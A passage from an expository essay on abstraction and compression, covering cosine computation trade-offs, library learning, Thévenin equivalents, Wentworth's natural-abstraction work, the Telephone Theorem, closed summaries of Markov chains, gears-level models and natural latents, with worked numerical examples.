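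There is good evidence that chunks save working memory, but most of it concerns abbreviations, whereas Ruthenis's four steps end with a black box. A more direct test would be to teach two groups the same rule, only one with its derivation, and compare how much else each group could keep in mind while using it.

### Three ways to store cosine

Remembering less usually means calculating more. Suppose someone wants cosines of angles from 0 to 90 degrees to seven decimal places:

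| What to store | How much to store | Work for each new angle |
|---|---|---|
| A table | About 2,500 values | Look up two neighbouring values and draw a straight line between them |
| The series | Seven coefficients | Seven multiplications and six additions |
| D'Alembert's equation, with the first zero at 90° | One equation and one number | About 25 square roots, then about 50 more uses of the equation |

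The size of the table depends on the gap between its entries. If the gap is h radians, a straight line between neighbouring entries is wrong by at most h²/8, so keeping the error below 0.00000005 requires a gap of about 0.0006 radians. A table in steps of one degree has only 91 entries, but its error can reach 0.00004.

D'Alembert's equation lets us calculate the cosine of half an angle using a square root. Halving 90° about 25 times gives an angle smaller than 0.00000005 radians, and any other angle is close enough to a multiple of it. To reach that multiple quickly, we keep the cosines of two neighbouring multiples and double our way up in 25 steps, using the equation twice in each step. The calculation also needs many extra digits, because the cosine of such a small angle is very close to 1.

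Nobody would calculate this way for long. But the equation can be worth remembering even with a table at hand, because we can also use it to explain what a table doesn't show, such as why two notes of nearly the same pitch beat when played together.

Practice tends to move people towards storing answers. A child who first works out 6 × 7 by repeated addition eventually just remembers 42. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski (1998), in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, note that people who get faster at arithmetic often do so by replacing several steps with a single recall. They keep an input and its output without the procedure that connects them, so this is better evidence for Ruthenis's claim than SF's digits are. But they are still storing a table of individual answers, and remembering that 6 × 7 = 42 doesn't help them work out 16 × 17.

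Mathematical software combines the methods. *Numerical Superoptimization for Library Learning* (Regehr, Briles and colleagues, 2026) explains that programmers commonly begin with *range reduction*, which for cosine means using its repetition and symmetry to replace a large angle with a small one. They then evaluate a polynomial with a few stored coefficients. Because these two laws keep the angle small, the polynomial can be short and the calculation fast.

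### How programs choose what to name

A library-learning program has to decide which functions to store. The standard approach is to minimise *total description length*, which is the length of the library plus the length of all the programs when rewritten to use it. Like a name in a proof, a function is worth adding only if it saves more symbols in the programs that use it than its definition adds.

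Finding the best helper is hard because a more specific helper saves more each time but fits fewer programs. Suppose the programs are AAX, AAY and ABX, and a helper fixes the symbols in some of the positions. Its score is the number of programs it fits times the number of symbols it fixes. A helper that fixes only the first A fits all three programs and scores 3 × 1 = 3. One that fixes both As fits two and scores 2 × 2 = 4, and one that fixes all of AAX fits one and scores 1 × 3 = 3. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that finding the best single helper is NP-complete even in this simple setting, so no algorithm can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP. Programs such as DreamCoder and Stitch therefore rely on shortcuts, such as adding the most valuable helper first and then recalculating.

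Short code isn't always the goal. Regehr and colleagues built GrowLibm, which looks for mathematical functions that would make scientific software faster and more accurate if an expert wrote special routines for them. It uses Herbie, a program that rewrites formulas to reduce rounding error, to generate hundreds of thousands of candidates. It then ranks them by

frequency × urgency ÷ size.

Frequency is how often the candidate appears in Herbie's search. Urgency, between 0 and 1, is how far Herbie falls short of full accuracy when it calculates the function with what is already available. A candidate with frequency 1,000, urgency 0.01 and size 2 scores 5, while one with frequency 200, urgency 0.5 and size 4 scores 25.

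Several of the functions it selected involve cosine. The table gives the average error, in bits out of 64, and the relative running cost of the plain formula and of the special routine:

| Function | Error: plain → special | Cost: plain → special | Times Herbie used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos 2x − 1 | 15.3 → 0.3 | 2.4 → 2.6 | 10 |
| cos(xy) | 27.3 → 7.7 | 2.1 → 4.1 | 4 |
| cos(x/y) | 26.9 → 0.1 | 2.2 → 1,900,000 | 0 |
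| cos⁴ x | 0.4 → 0.4 | 4.1 → 3.5 | 41 |

Like 1 − cos x, the formula cos 2x − 1 loses accuracy on a computer when x is near 0, because it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. Both can be fixed by rewriting them with a squared sine, which here gives −2 sin² x. The formula is worth storing under a name for the sake of accuracy, since it is already so short that the name saves only a few symbols per use.

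Computing cos(xy) goes wrong when the product is very large, because the rounding error in xy can exceed a full turn of the circle. The special routine calculates the rounded product z and its error e separately, then applies the addition rule to cos(z + e). Division leaves an error that the computer can't store exactly, so an accurate cos(x/y) takes far more work. GrowLibm had selected cos(x/y) on the assumption that an expert could make any candidate perfectly accurate with a fifth of the computation the plain formula needs. The accurate version actually needed more than 800,000 times as much computation as the plain formula, and Herbie never used it.

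With the new functions available, some calculations were up to 2.2 times as fast for the same accuracy, by Herbie's estimates. For one map calculation, the best achievable accuracy rose from 56.0 to 93.5 per cent. The gains were smaller in finished software. When the researchers put three of the functions into a mapping library and timed five map projections, two ran faster (by 5.1 and 0.1 per cent), two ran slower (by 3.9 and 6.5 per cent), and one didn't change.

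GrowLibm learns from existing code, so its choices suit new code only to the extent that the new code resembles the old. Regehr and colleagues ran it on software for maps, fluid properties and spacecraft, and the three lists it produced had no function in common. The spacecraft code needed powers of cosine, while the fluids code needed only a routine for powers of (x − 1)², which Herbie then used 87 times.

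## Summaries of physical systems

Unlike summaries in mathematics, most summaries of physical systems are approximate, but simple electrical circuits come close to being an exception.

### Thévenin's theorem

In 1883 Léon Charles Thévenin, a French telegraph engineer, showed that a sealed box of batteries and resistors with two terminals behaves from outside like one voltage source in series with one resistor, however complicated the wiring is. Hermann von Helmholtz had published the result thirty years earlier. The resistors must be *linear*, meaning that the voltage across each is proportional to the current through it. The box may contain sources of fixed voltage or fixed current, but the result doesn't apply to a box that forces the same current through whatever is connected to it.

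In a linear network, the effects of separate causes add up. If a device draws a current I from the terminals, the voltage between them is V₀, the voltage with nothing attached, minus a drop proportional to I:

V = V₀ − RI

Two numbers specify this line, whether the box contains two resistors or two million.

Take a 12-volt source in series with a 4-ohm resistor, and put a 12-ohm resistor across the output.

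- With nothing attached, the current flows through both resistors, so it is 12/16 = 0.75 amps. The voltage across the 12-ohm resistor is 0.75 × 12 = 9 volts, which is V₀.
- To find R, replace the source with a plain wire and work out the resistance between the terminals. The two resistors now lie side by side, which gives (4 × 12)/(4 + 12) = 3 ohms.
- A 6-ohm load therefore draws 9/(3 + 6) = 1 amp.

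The full circuit gives the same answer. The load and the 12-ohm resistor in parallel have a resistance of 4 ohms, so the source drives 12/(4 + 4) = 1.5 amps. The voltage across the pair is 6 volts, which sends 1 amp through the load and half an amp through the 12-ohm resistor.

An engineer can use the result as a part in a larger circuit, as premise 4 requires. If she adds a 3-ohm resistor in series with the output and a 6-ohm resistor across the new terminals, she can start from 9 volts and 3 ohms and use the same method to get a new equivalent of 4.5 volts and 3 ohms. A ladder of a thousand such stages takes a thousand small calculations, with only two numbers carried from each to the next.

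The equivalent is a black box that matches the real circuit at its terminals but not inside. With nothing attached, the real circuit gives off 12 × 0.75 = 9 watts of heat, while the equivalent gives off none because no current flows in it. Another circuit, with an 18-volt source and 6-ohm resistors in both positions, also has an equivalent of 9 volts and 3 ohms, but it gives off 27 watts with nothing attached. Nobody could tell the two circuits apart by measuring voltage and current at the terminals, but anyone could by measuring their heat.

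The heat can also make the equivalent's prediction wrong. If a wire joins the terminals of the 12-volt box, the equivalent predicts a steady 3 amps. All of that current flows through the 4-ohm resistor, which gives off 36 watts of heat. A resistor rated for 5 watts would soon burn out, and the current would stop.

### What matters far away

Most physical summaries are lossy. A mole of helium contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms, and a full description in classical physics takes six numbers for each, three for its position and three for its velocity. The ideal gas law relates just four quantities:

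PV = nRT

In the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, P is the pressure, V the volume, n the number of moles, T the temperature in kelvins, and R a constant, about 8.314. One mole of gas at 300 kelvins in a 25-litre tank has a pressure of 8.314 × 300/0.025, or about 99,800 pascals, close to atmospheric pressure.

John Wentworth has a general explanation of why so few numbers are enough. According to *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, the Topos Institute's slides for his talk, everyday abstraction usually means summarising the information from one part of the world that is relevant "far away". For the gas, "far away" can mean far in the future. Wentworth had earlier raised the problem that anything counts as a summary if people can choose the questions to fit it. His proposal deals with this by fixing the questions in advance as all questions about distant things.

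Collisions destroy most of the detail in a gas. When two atoms collide, a small error in where they meet becomes a much larger error in their directions afterwards. If each collision multiplies the error by a hundred, an error of one part in 10²⁰ grows as large as the quantity itself after ten collisions, and an atom in the tank collides billions of times a second.

In a sealed, insulated tank of helium, collisions don't change the gas's volume V, the number of atoms or their total energy E. Since E is 3nRT/2 for helium, the pressure is 2E/(3V). These conserved quantities are enough to calculate the pressure an hour from now, even though nobody can calculate where a particular atom will be.

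*Maybe Insensitive Functions Are a Natural Ontology Generator* compares the gas with functions chosen at random. One such function turns a million binary digits into one, with the output for each possible input decided by a coin toss. Someone who knows all but 50 of the digits still faces 2⁵⁰ possible inputs, and almost exactly half of them give the answer 1, so knowing 999,950 digits is hardly better than knowing none. Almost all functions of many inputs behave like this, and so does the later position of an atom in the gas.

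A sum, by contrast, can be estimated well even when a few of its terms are unknown. Someone who knows all but 50 of a million binary digits, and assumes that half of the missing ones are 1s, will be wrong about the total number of 1s by at most 25. The energy of a gas is a sum over its atoms, so not knowing about a few of them hardly affects the estimate.

The same idea applies outside physics. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, gives the example of a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but it can ignore the motion of each hair, because noise quickly swamps any effect the hairs have.

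Whether an observer counts as far away depends on the observer's size as well as distance. A person in a smoky room feels a steady air pressure, but a smoke particle viewed under a microscope jitters because air molecules hit it from all sides and their impacts don't quite balance. Predicting the particle's next movement requires detail that the gas law leaves out.

### The Telephone Theorem

In the game of telephone, players whisper a message along a line and it usually arrives garbled. Wentworth treats the game as a model of any influence that passes through many stages. These might be layers of air between a toaster and a thermometer, or successive moments in a gas's history.

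Erik and colleagues turned Wentworth's informal result into a precise theorem with two assumptions. The first is that the original message M₀ and the later messages M₁, M₂ and so on form a *Markov chain*, meaning that each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The second is that each message is either discrete, like a word, or continuous with a probability density, like a temperature.

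Let fₙ(Mₙ) be the list of probabilities that a listener who hears only Mₙ should assign to the possible original messages. Then:

1. P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)), so the list keeps everything that Mₙ reveals about the original.
2. As n grows, fₙ(Mₙ) converges in probability to some limit f∞. For any margin of error, the chance that the two differ by more than that margin shrinks to zero.

The first part is nearly immediate because the list consists of the probabilities in question. The proof of the second uses *mutual information*, which measures how much hearing Mₙ reduces a listener's uncertainty about M₀. This quantity never rises, because a later message can't contain more information about the original than an earlier one. It also can't fall below zero, so the losses must shrink towards zero. When the loss between two neighbouring messages is tiny, hearing both tells a listener almost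 nothing more about the original than hearing only the later one, so the two lists nearly agree. Showing that the lists also converge to a limit takes more care.

Suppose the original message is two binary digits, each chosen by tossing a coin. Every player passes on the second digit correctly but gets the first wrong one time in ten. After n players, the first digit is right with probability (1 + 0.8ⁿ)/2, which is 90 per cent after one player, 55 per cent after ten and less than 51 per cent after twenty. A listener far down the line therefore learns the second digit but almost nothing about the first.

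Wentworth concludes that information travels a long way only through *deterministic constraints*, quantities that are equal from one stage to the next. In a gas these are the conserved quantities. But the equality may hold only in the limit, as in his example of copying string. Someone cuts two pieces of string to match an old one, with a typical error of 1 millimetre in each, and throws the old one away. They then do the same with each new piece. After ten rounds there are 1,024 pieces. Their average length is typically about 1 millimetre from the original length, and further rounds hardly change it, because the new errors nearly cancel. Along a single line of copies, the typical error after ten rounds would be about 3.2 millimetres and would keep growing. So the average carries information any distance, although the chance that two successive averages are exactly equal is zero.

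Erik and colleagues stress this point in an appendix, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, and add that the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary. If every player copies a million-digit file perfectly, the theorem applies and the summary is the whole file. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect short summaries, but has since agreed that he overstated this. The theorem therefore doesn't establish premise 3, that a thing's behaviour has a short description. For gases, the evidence for this premise is the short list of conserved quantities known from physics.

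One reader's comment, *Uncharitable Summary*, calls the first part of the theorem a tautology and reduces the second to the observation that uncertainty must eventually stop growing. This is a fair description of the mathematics, but the theorem is still a useful guide to where to look, because it applies to any nested layers around an object, provided the inside affects the outside only through each layer.

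A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns only what happens after infinitely many stages. In a cup of hot tea, nobody could reconstruct where the molecules started after even a tiny fraction of a second. The tea's temperature stays informative for perhaps half an hour, but by the next day the tea is at room temperature and nobody can tell how hot it was. Temperature is the useful summary between those two times. Erik and colleagues therefore suggest looking for plateaus, stretches over which the surviving information stays nearly constant.

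Information can also last forever without being useful. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a ring of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Each cell affects three cells in the next step, and three is odd, so whether the ring's total number of 1s is odd or even never changes. But someone who has seen every cell except one still can't tell whether the total is odd or even. Wentworth's later work concentrates on *redundant* information, which people can recover from any one of many separate parts of a system. The speed of a turning gear is redundant because people can work it out from any small patch of the metal.

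### When a summary can be run forward

Energy is easy to predict because it stays the same. Many other useful summaries change, and predicting them may require going back to the details. Rosas and colleagues compare summaries that can be predicted without the details to software. A programmer who knows a and b can predict the result of the command c = a + b without knowing anything about the computer's transistors.

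Here are the chances of tomorrow's weather in two invented towns:

| Today | Town A: sun, cloud, rain | Town B: sun, cloud, rain |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| Cloud | 30%, 50%, 20% | 30%, 30%, 40% |
| Rain | 10%, 40%, 50% | 10%, 40%, 50% |

In Town A, we can merge sun and cloud into a single state, "dry". The chance of rain tomorrow is 20 per cent after any dry day and 50 per cent after any wet one, so someone who records only "dry" or "rain" can forecast rain as well as someone who records everything. Rosas and colleagues give the general condition for merging states a and b in a chain of three:

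p(c | a) = p(c | b)

To be merged, two states must have the same chance of leading to the third. No other merger works in Town A. For example, cloud has a 30 per cent chance of leading to sun, while rain has a 10 per cent chance.

In Town B, no merger works. Suppose someone there records only "dry" or "rain". The first dry day after rain is cloudy with probability 40/50, or 80 per cent, so the chance of rain on the following day is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 20 = 36 per cent. The chance falls to 29 per cent after two dry days and 27 per cent after three, and it keeps falling towards 26 per cent without reaching it. The best forecast from this record needs a separate state for every length of dry spell, whereas a record of sun, cloud and rain needs only three states. Discarding detail has made prediction harder, as it did with the clerk's bell. Rosas and colleagues describe a similar chain, with two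 causal states in the full description and infinitely many in the summary.

They call a summary *informationally closed* if a person who knows its whole past can't predict its future any better by learning the underlying details. If Z is the summary's past, X the past in full detail and Z′ the summary's future, the condition is

I(X; Z′ | Z) = 0

where I is the mutual information between X and Z′ for someone who already knows Z. They prove that this is equivalent to *causal closure*, which uses the causal states of computational mechanics. Sort the detailed histories into classes according to what they imply about the summary's future, then sort the summary's own histories in the same way. The summary is causally closed if the two sets of classes match.

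The Ehrenfest model describes a simplified gas in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with some fixed probability, say one half. With 40 molecules there are 2⁴⁰ arrangements, about a trillion. If 30 molecules are on the left, the left-hand count falls to 29 with probability 3/8, rises to 31 with probability 1/8, and otherwise stays the same, no matter which 30 they are. This count, which has only 41 possible values, is therefore a closed summary, and someone who wants to control its future value has to control only its present one.

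This depends on the molecules being alike. If 20 of them were heavier and moved less often, the total count would not be enough to give the probabilities of the next count. Separate counts for the two kinds would be enough, and they have only 441 possible combinations.

A summary can look complete from outside even when the details it leaves out would help predict its future. Suppose a person calls out "heads" or "tails" once a minute but tosses the coin for each call a minute early. Listeners hear a series of fair tosses, and past calls don't help them guess the next one. Someone who can see the coin knows the next call for certain. A four-state chain in Rosas and colleagues' paper has this structure. Its summary isn't *informationally closed*, because seeing the full process improves predictions of the summary. They still call it *computationally closed*, because the summary's causal states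 come from merging those of the full process.

Rosas and colleagues describe mergers that preserve the Markov property as the exception. When closure holds, it can save a lot of computation. In some simulations of refugees' movements, the number of people at each location is a closed summary, so the amount of computation depends mostly on the number of locations rather than the number of people.

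A closed summary can also have a closed summary of its own. Rosas and colleagues consider a walker who wanders through a network of tightly knit communities, usually staying within one and occasionally moving to another. The walker's current community is a closed summary of the walker's exact position. If communities of the same size are interchangeable, the community's size is a closed summary of the community. This example shows premise 4 holding in a physical setting that involves chance, without errors building up.

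But a closed summary isn't necessarily useful. A description that never changes, such as "the town has weather", is closed. So is a record of pure noise, because no detail about the past would help predict it.

### The case for knowing the interior

A summary that is right about a system may be wrong after someone repairs, redesigns or breaks the system. Suppose the resistor across the output fails in each of the two boxes that Thévenin's theorem reduces to 9 volts and 3 ohms. In the first box this leaves 12 volts and 4 ohms, so the 6-ohm load draws 1.2 amps instead of 1. In the second it leaves 18 volts and 6 ohms, so the load draws 1.5 amps. Both currents can be calculated from the wiring diagrams, but not from the original equivalent alone.

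Wentworth built a theory of discarding detail, but he also argues for keeping some of it. He distinguishes *behavioural* models, which cover only inputs and outputs, from *gears-level* models, which also describe the interior. In *Gears vs Behavior*, he imagines a gearbox with a crank on one side and a wheel on the other. Given enough measurements, a statistical program could predict the wheel's rotation from the crank's almost perfectly. But a box with three gears can turn the wheel exactly as a box with five does, and the program's predictions don't reveal which is inside. A gears-level model specifies the gears, so opening the box could prove it wrong even if it had predicted every turn of the wheel.

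Wentworth adds a switch on top of the box that disconnects the gears. Nobody has ever flipped it, so its effect can't be learned from the measurements, but someone who knows the mechanism can work it out by looking at where the switch leads.

In 1958 William Phillips published a study of almost a century of British data, which showed that wages rose faster when unemployment was low. Some economists thought a government could use this relationship, known as the *Phillips curve*, to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. In the late 1960s Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued that the relationship would break down if governments relied on it. Their models included the behaviour of the firms and workers behind the curve. Firms hire more workers when prices rise faster than wages, but once workers expect the inflation, they ask for higher wages and the extra jobs disappear.

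In a simple version, with all figures in per cent:

inflation = expected inflation + (5 − unemployment)

If people expect inflation of 2 per cent, a government can bring unemployment down to 3 per cent by letting inflation reach 4 per cent. Once people expect 4 per cent, the same inflation leaves unemployment at 5 per cent, and the government needs inflation of 6 per cent to bring unemployment back to 3 per cent.

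In the United States in 1969, inflation was about 5.5 per cent and unemployment 3.5 per cent. By 1975 both had risen, inflation to about 9 per cent and unemployment to 8.5 per cent. The episode isn't a clean test, because a jump in oil prices contributed, but Friedman and Phelps had predicted such a result in advance and the curve's users had not. In 1976 Robert Lucas drew the general lesson that a statistical pattern may fail as a guide to policy, because a new policy changes the behaviour that produced the pattern.

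Modelling a system's parts takes extra work, because the modeller has to check that they affect one another only in the ways the model allows. Wentworth accepts that a behavioural model can predict very well when data are plentiful and the system doesn't change. A model of the parts can also get them wrong. After Lucas's critique, many economists built models from the decisions of individual households and firms, but the standard ones largely left out banks and gave little warning of the 2008 financial crisis.

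### Gears are summaries too

A steel gear weighing 100 grams contains about 10²⁴ atoms, and a gears-level model replaces their motions with one number, the gear's speed of rotation. "Expected inflation" likewise replaces the beliefs of millions of people with a single percentage. A gears-level model therefore still relies on black boxes, but it uses several small ones instead of a behavioural model's single large one.

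Wentworth agrees, and uses this point to argue that a good gear should affect everything else through only a few numbers. He still sees a difference in kind between a model with no internal parts and a model with any. Dividing a machine into just two parts lets people predict what happens when they break one and leave the other intact. How much further to divide it depends on what might change. A mechanic can usually stop at the gears, while an engineer designing a gear for a rocket engine has to calculate the stresses inside it.

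The objection to Ruthenis's four steps still applies after the reply, but to fewer cases. A person who only uses a thing can reasonably set aside its inner workings, but someone who may have to repair it needs to understand at least one more layer.

A simplified model of a system's interior can be wrong even when it gives the right outputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out a test for this in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A researcher changes something in the real system, lets it run, and summarises the result, then makes the matching change in the simplified model and runs that. The model is faithful if the two results agree for every change it covers.

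One example is a circuit with four binary inputs. One gate returns 1 if the first two inputs match, a second returns 1 if the last two match, and a third returns 1 if the first two gates agree. The circuit therefore outputs 1 exactly when an even number of inputs are 1. A circuit whose first gate compared the first and third inputs, and whose second gate compared the second and fourth, would have the same input-output mapping if its third gate were unchanged. But if the second gate in each circuit sticks at 1, the circuits give different outputs for the inputs 0, 0, 1, 1. The first circuit returns 1 because its first two inputs match. The other returns 0 because its first and third inputs don't.

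The test's result depends on what counts as changing one part. Geiger and colleagues also describe a model in which one part holds the first gate's value, another computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer. Anyone can translate between this model and the original circuit without losing information. Holding the second gate at 1 in the circuit corresponds to making the final-answer part copy the first gate's value in the new model. If that counts as a single change, the two models pass or fail together, but if the only change allowed is holding a part at a fixed value, they describe different machines.

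## Would different reasoners form the same abstractions?

A mechanic can describe a spinning gear by its speed and temperature. Someone else could record the sum and difference of those two numbers without losing information, since anyone can calculate the originals from them. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that a wide range of reasoners would settle on roughly the mechanic's description.

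Erik and colleagues break the hypothesis into smaller claims, which come down to three:

- **Good summaries exist.** Much of the world has descriptions far smaller than itself that still support accurate predictions.
- **They are few and distinct.** Reasoners draw on a fairly small stock of summaries that don't shade into one another. Speed and temperature belong to the stock, but "three times the speed plus twice the temperature" doesn't.
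- **Different reasoners find them.** Most reasoners use part of the stock, and a general-purpose reasoner can learn the rest. People who have never seen snow have no concept of it, but need only a few examples to acquire one.

Hardly anyone disputes that good summaries exist, since the gas law is one. The other two claims have much less theoretical support. Erik and colleagues point out that Wentworth's mathematics defines all the widely shared information in a system at once and doesn't divide it into separate concepts such as speed and temperature. When they wrote in 2023, no theorem showed that any class of reasoners must learn the same summaries.

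Ruthenis's argument from limited memory doesn't fill this gap. A reasoner who can't store everything has to leave something out, but the limit alone doesn't determine what. Suppose a weather station can send one binary digit a day about whether tomorrow will be hot or cold and wet or dry, with all four combinations equally likely. A farmer would want the digit to report rain, and an ice-cream seller would want it to report heat. Those two digits would share no information, even though both people face the same limit.

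### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is a quantity that a reasoner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what they do observe. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one reasoner's latent variable can be worked out from another's. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain the observations with different latent variables.

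Suppose a shop prints raffle tickets in pairs. It tosses a coin to choose red or blue for both tickets in the pair, then prints a separate random number on each. Alice explains the tickets by the colour of the pair, which meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once she knows the colour, one ticket tells her nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** She can read the colour off either ticket alone.

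Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a *natural latent*. They prove that if Alice's variable is a natural latent, she can recover it from any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Once the value of Bob's variable is fixed, the two tickets are independent. But either ticket alone determines Alice's colour. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so the value of Bob's variable must determine the colour.

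The converse also holds. Bob can use either whole ticket as his variable, because someone who knows one ticket can't learn anything more about it from the other. If Alice wants a guarantee that covers both choices, her variable has to be recoverable from each ticket alone, which is the redundancy condition.

A natural latent is therefore the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations, since every other such variable contains it. Here limited memory does help determine which summary a reasoner keeps. If Alice and Bob both need to predict one ticket from the other and want to store as little as possible, they will both store the colour, perhaps under different names. Wentworth and Lorell offer this as a reason to expect convergence, not a theorem. If Bob has plenty of memory, he might simply remember the first ticket instead.

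Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two coins are each fair on their own but land the same way three times out of four. Neither coin determines the other, so only a constant meets the redundancy condition exactly, and a constant doesn't explain why the coins tend to match. Alice might explain the match by treating the second coin as an unreliable copy of the first, while Bob treats the first as an unreliable copy of the second. They make the same predictions, but neither can work out the other's variable with certainty from their own.

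### A coin with an unknown bias

Most real cases are approximate. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol has a coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. She tosses it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 tosses.

The chance of heads satisfies mediation exactly, because the two batches are independent given that chance. The winning side nearly satisfies redundancy. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side won the first, compared with one bit for someone who has seen neither. The approximate version of the theorem adds up the errors, so knowing the chance of heads leaves an average of at most about 0.12 bits (2 × 0.058) of uncertainty about which side won the first batch.

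The winning side isn't a natural latent, though, because it doesn't explain enough. If heads won the first batch by 900 to 100, heads will probably win the second by a similar margin. Carol could keep a finer record by rounding the chance of heads, but finer records are harder to recover from a single batch:

| What Carol records | How often the two batches give the same record | Correlation left between the batches once she knows the record |
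|---|---|---|
| Whether heads is more likely than tails | 98% | 0.99 |
| The chance of heads, to the nearest tenth | 86% | 0.77 |
| The chance of heads, to the nearest hundredth | About 25% | 0.03 |

The last two correlations are for a chance of heads near one half. The conflict remains with longer batches, which make any given record easier to recover but also reveal finer differences that the record doesn't explain.

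A weaker form of redundancy avoids rounding and requires only that someone who has seen one batch learns little more about the latent variable from the other. For Carol's coin, the other batch adds about half a bit, however long the batches are. Wentworth and Lorell call variables that satisfy this weaker condition *stochastic* natural latents. They call a natural latent *deterministic* if each observation determines it. Deterministic latents give Alice a much cleaner guarantee, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a good stochastic latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too.

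*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof in August 2025, but it contained an invalid step. A note in the online version of *Natural Latents* describes the problem as still open, but David Lorell published a new proof in August 2026, which he found with the help of AI systems and checked in Lean. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many possible values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic one. Others have since reduced the factor to 96 and shown that it can't be lower than 1.948.

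The result settles the question of principle but doesn't yet help with Carol's coin. Her stochastic latent has a total error of about one bit, half a bit for each batch, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with an error of at most about 96 bits. But the two batches share only about 3.9 bits of information, so even a record that is always blank has an error no larger than that. Because of the factor of 96, the theorem is informative only when the stochastic errors are tiny.

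### What Alice and Bob must already share

The theorem's guarantee holds only if Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of observations. If Bob believed that the shop chose each ticket's colour separately, he would see no connection to explain and would need no latent variable, so Alice would have nothing to recover the colour from.

The assumption is reasonable for two people who have watched the same shop for years, but less so for a person and a bat, who don't observe the same things. W. V. Quine argued that theories with identical predictions can still differ radically in what they posit, and Wentworth and Lorell partly answer him. Their theorem applies to reasoners who already agree on predictions, but it doesn't explain how they came to agree.

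Alice and Bob also have to divide the world into the same two observations. Erik and colleagues show how much this matters using two particles that are either both to the left of some point or both to the right. If we describe the pair by the position of each particle, the side is redundant, because either position reveals it. But physicists often describe a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between its members, which together contain the same information as the two positions. In this description only the centre of mass reveals the side, so nothing is redundant.

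Wentworth and Lorell state this assumption and usually have in mind observations from different places or times. That is a sensible default, since physical influences travel from place to place. But two reasoners who divide a situation into parts differently may find different natural latents in it, and the theory doesn't determine which division is right.

A variable may also be recoverable in principle but not in practice. If Bob stored only an encrypted copy of both tickets, the theorem would still apply, but Alice couldn't feasibly work out the colour without the key. Erik and colleagues conclude that a complete theory has to cover how reasoners represent information as well as which information they keep. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth (2025) agrees that this is unfinished and lists the question of which representations are natural among the next problems to solve.

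### Different goals and different capacities

The farmer and the ice-cream seller disagreed because they wanted different things. The essay *Natural Abstraction* uses a simple model to study when agents with different goals would choose the same compression. In the model, an agent observes the state of the world, compresses it into one of a limited number of messages, and then acts on the message alone.

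If goals can be anything at all, one source of information is rarely at least as good as another for every goal. David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that this is true only if the second source can be produced from the first by merging or scrambling its messages. For example, a forecast of both heat and rain is at least as good for every goal as a forecast of rain alone. But when two different compressions sort the states into the same number of non-empty groups, neither is at least as good as the other for every goal.

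Agreement becomes possible when agents share a world that limits how they can get what they want. In one of the essay's examples, a storeroom has a blue door with four keys and a red door with five. Each morning a guard picks one key at random for each door, and only those two keys will work that day. The blue lock jams one time in a hundred. A clerk gets a message from the guard and then has one chance to try a key.

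If the guard has only four possible messages, the best plan is to report the blue key, which gets the clerk in 99 per cent of the time. Four messages can't distinguish five red keys, so reporting the red key would work at most 80 per cent of the time. With five possible messages, the guard should report the red key, which always works. In both cases the best plan is the same whatever the clerk wants from the storeroom, so clerks with quite different goals agree on what the guard should report.

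However, the best message changes with capacity. The blue key gives no information about the red one, so a guard with five messages keeps none of the information that a guard with four would keep. In another of the essay's examples, one summary is best for every goal with four messages, no summary is best for every goal with five to 13, and one is again best for every goal with 14. If real environments were like this, a reasoner with more memory might replace our concepts rather than just add detail to them.

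These environments are artificial, and the essay doesn't estimate how common they are. It also describes Wentworth's reply that a reasoner can use a summary without holding all of it. For example, people reason about the traits oak trees share because of their DNA, though nobody has memorised an oak's genome. A short pointer to a large summary may be enough, much as a chunk in working memory can point to something in long-term memory. This weakens the link between a reasoner's capacity and its concepts, but it is unclear by how much, because the model doesn't include pointers.

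### Choosing a level of detail in physics

Wentworth's favourite argument for convergence is about a gas, in which only a few conserved quantities stay useful for prediction. A human, an alien and a superintelligence would all be left with the same few quantities, whatever their goals. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* he calls this a "territory-first" argument, because it depends on the gas and hardly at all on the mind studying it.

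But physicists also have to choose which differences between particles to track, and the choice affects quantities such as entropy. Suppose a partition separates two kinds of argon at the same temperature and pressure, one mole of each, and the only way to tell them apart is a test that few people know. When the partition is removed, people who can't tell the two kinds apart would say the entropy is unchanged, while those who can would say the gases have mixed and the entropy has risen by 2R ln 2, or about 11.5 joules per kelvin. Edwin Jaynes used a case like this to argue that both are right. Only someone with a membrane that let through just one kind of argon could have obtained work from the mixing, up to about 3,500 joules at 300 kelvins.

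*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) makes the point more generally, using category theory. Judgements about a summary depend on the observer's perspective. Looking for the best summary reduces this dependence, but which summary is best still depends on the property someone has chosen to optimise and the range of summaries they allow.

The argon example shows that observers have some choice in how they summarise a gas, but not that any summary would do. The number of atoms of each kind stays constant whether or not anyone can tell the kinds apart, while the position of a particular atom soon becomes useless to everyone for prediction. Someone who treats all the argon as one kind has a coarser version of the summary used by someone who tells the kinds apart, and the two summaries don't conflict. This is compatible with a limited set of good summaries, of which different observers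 use different ones.

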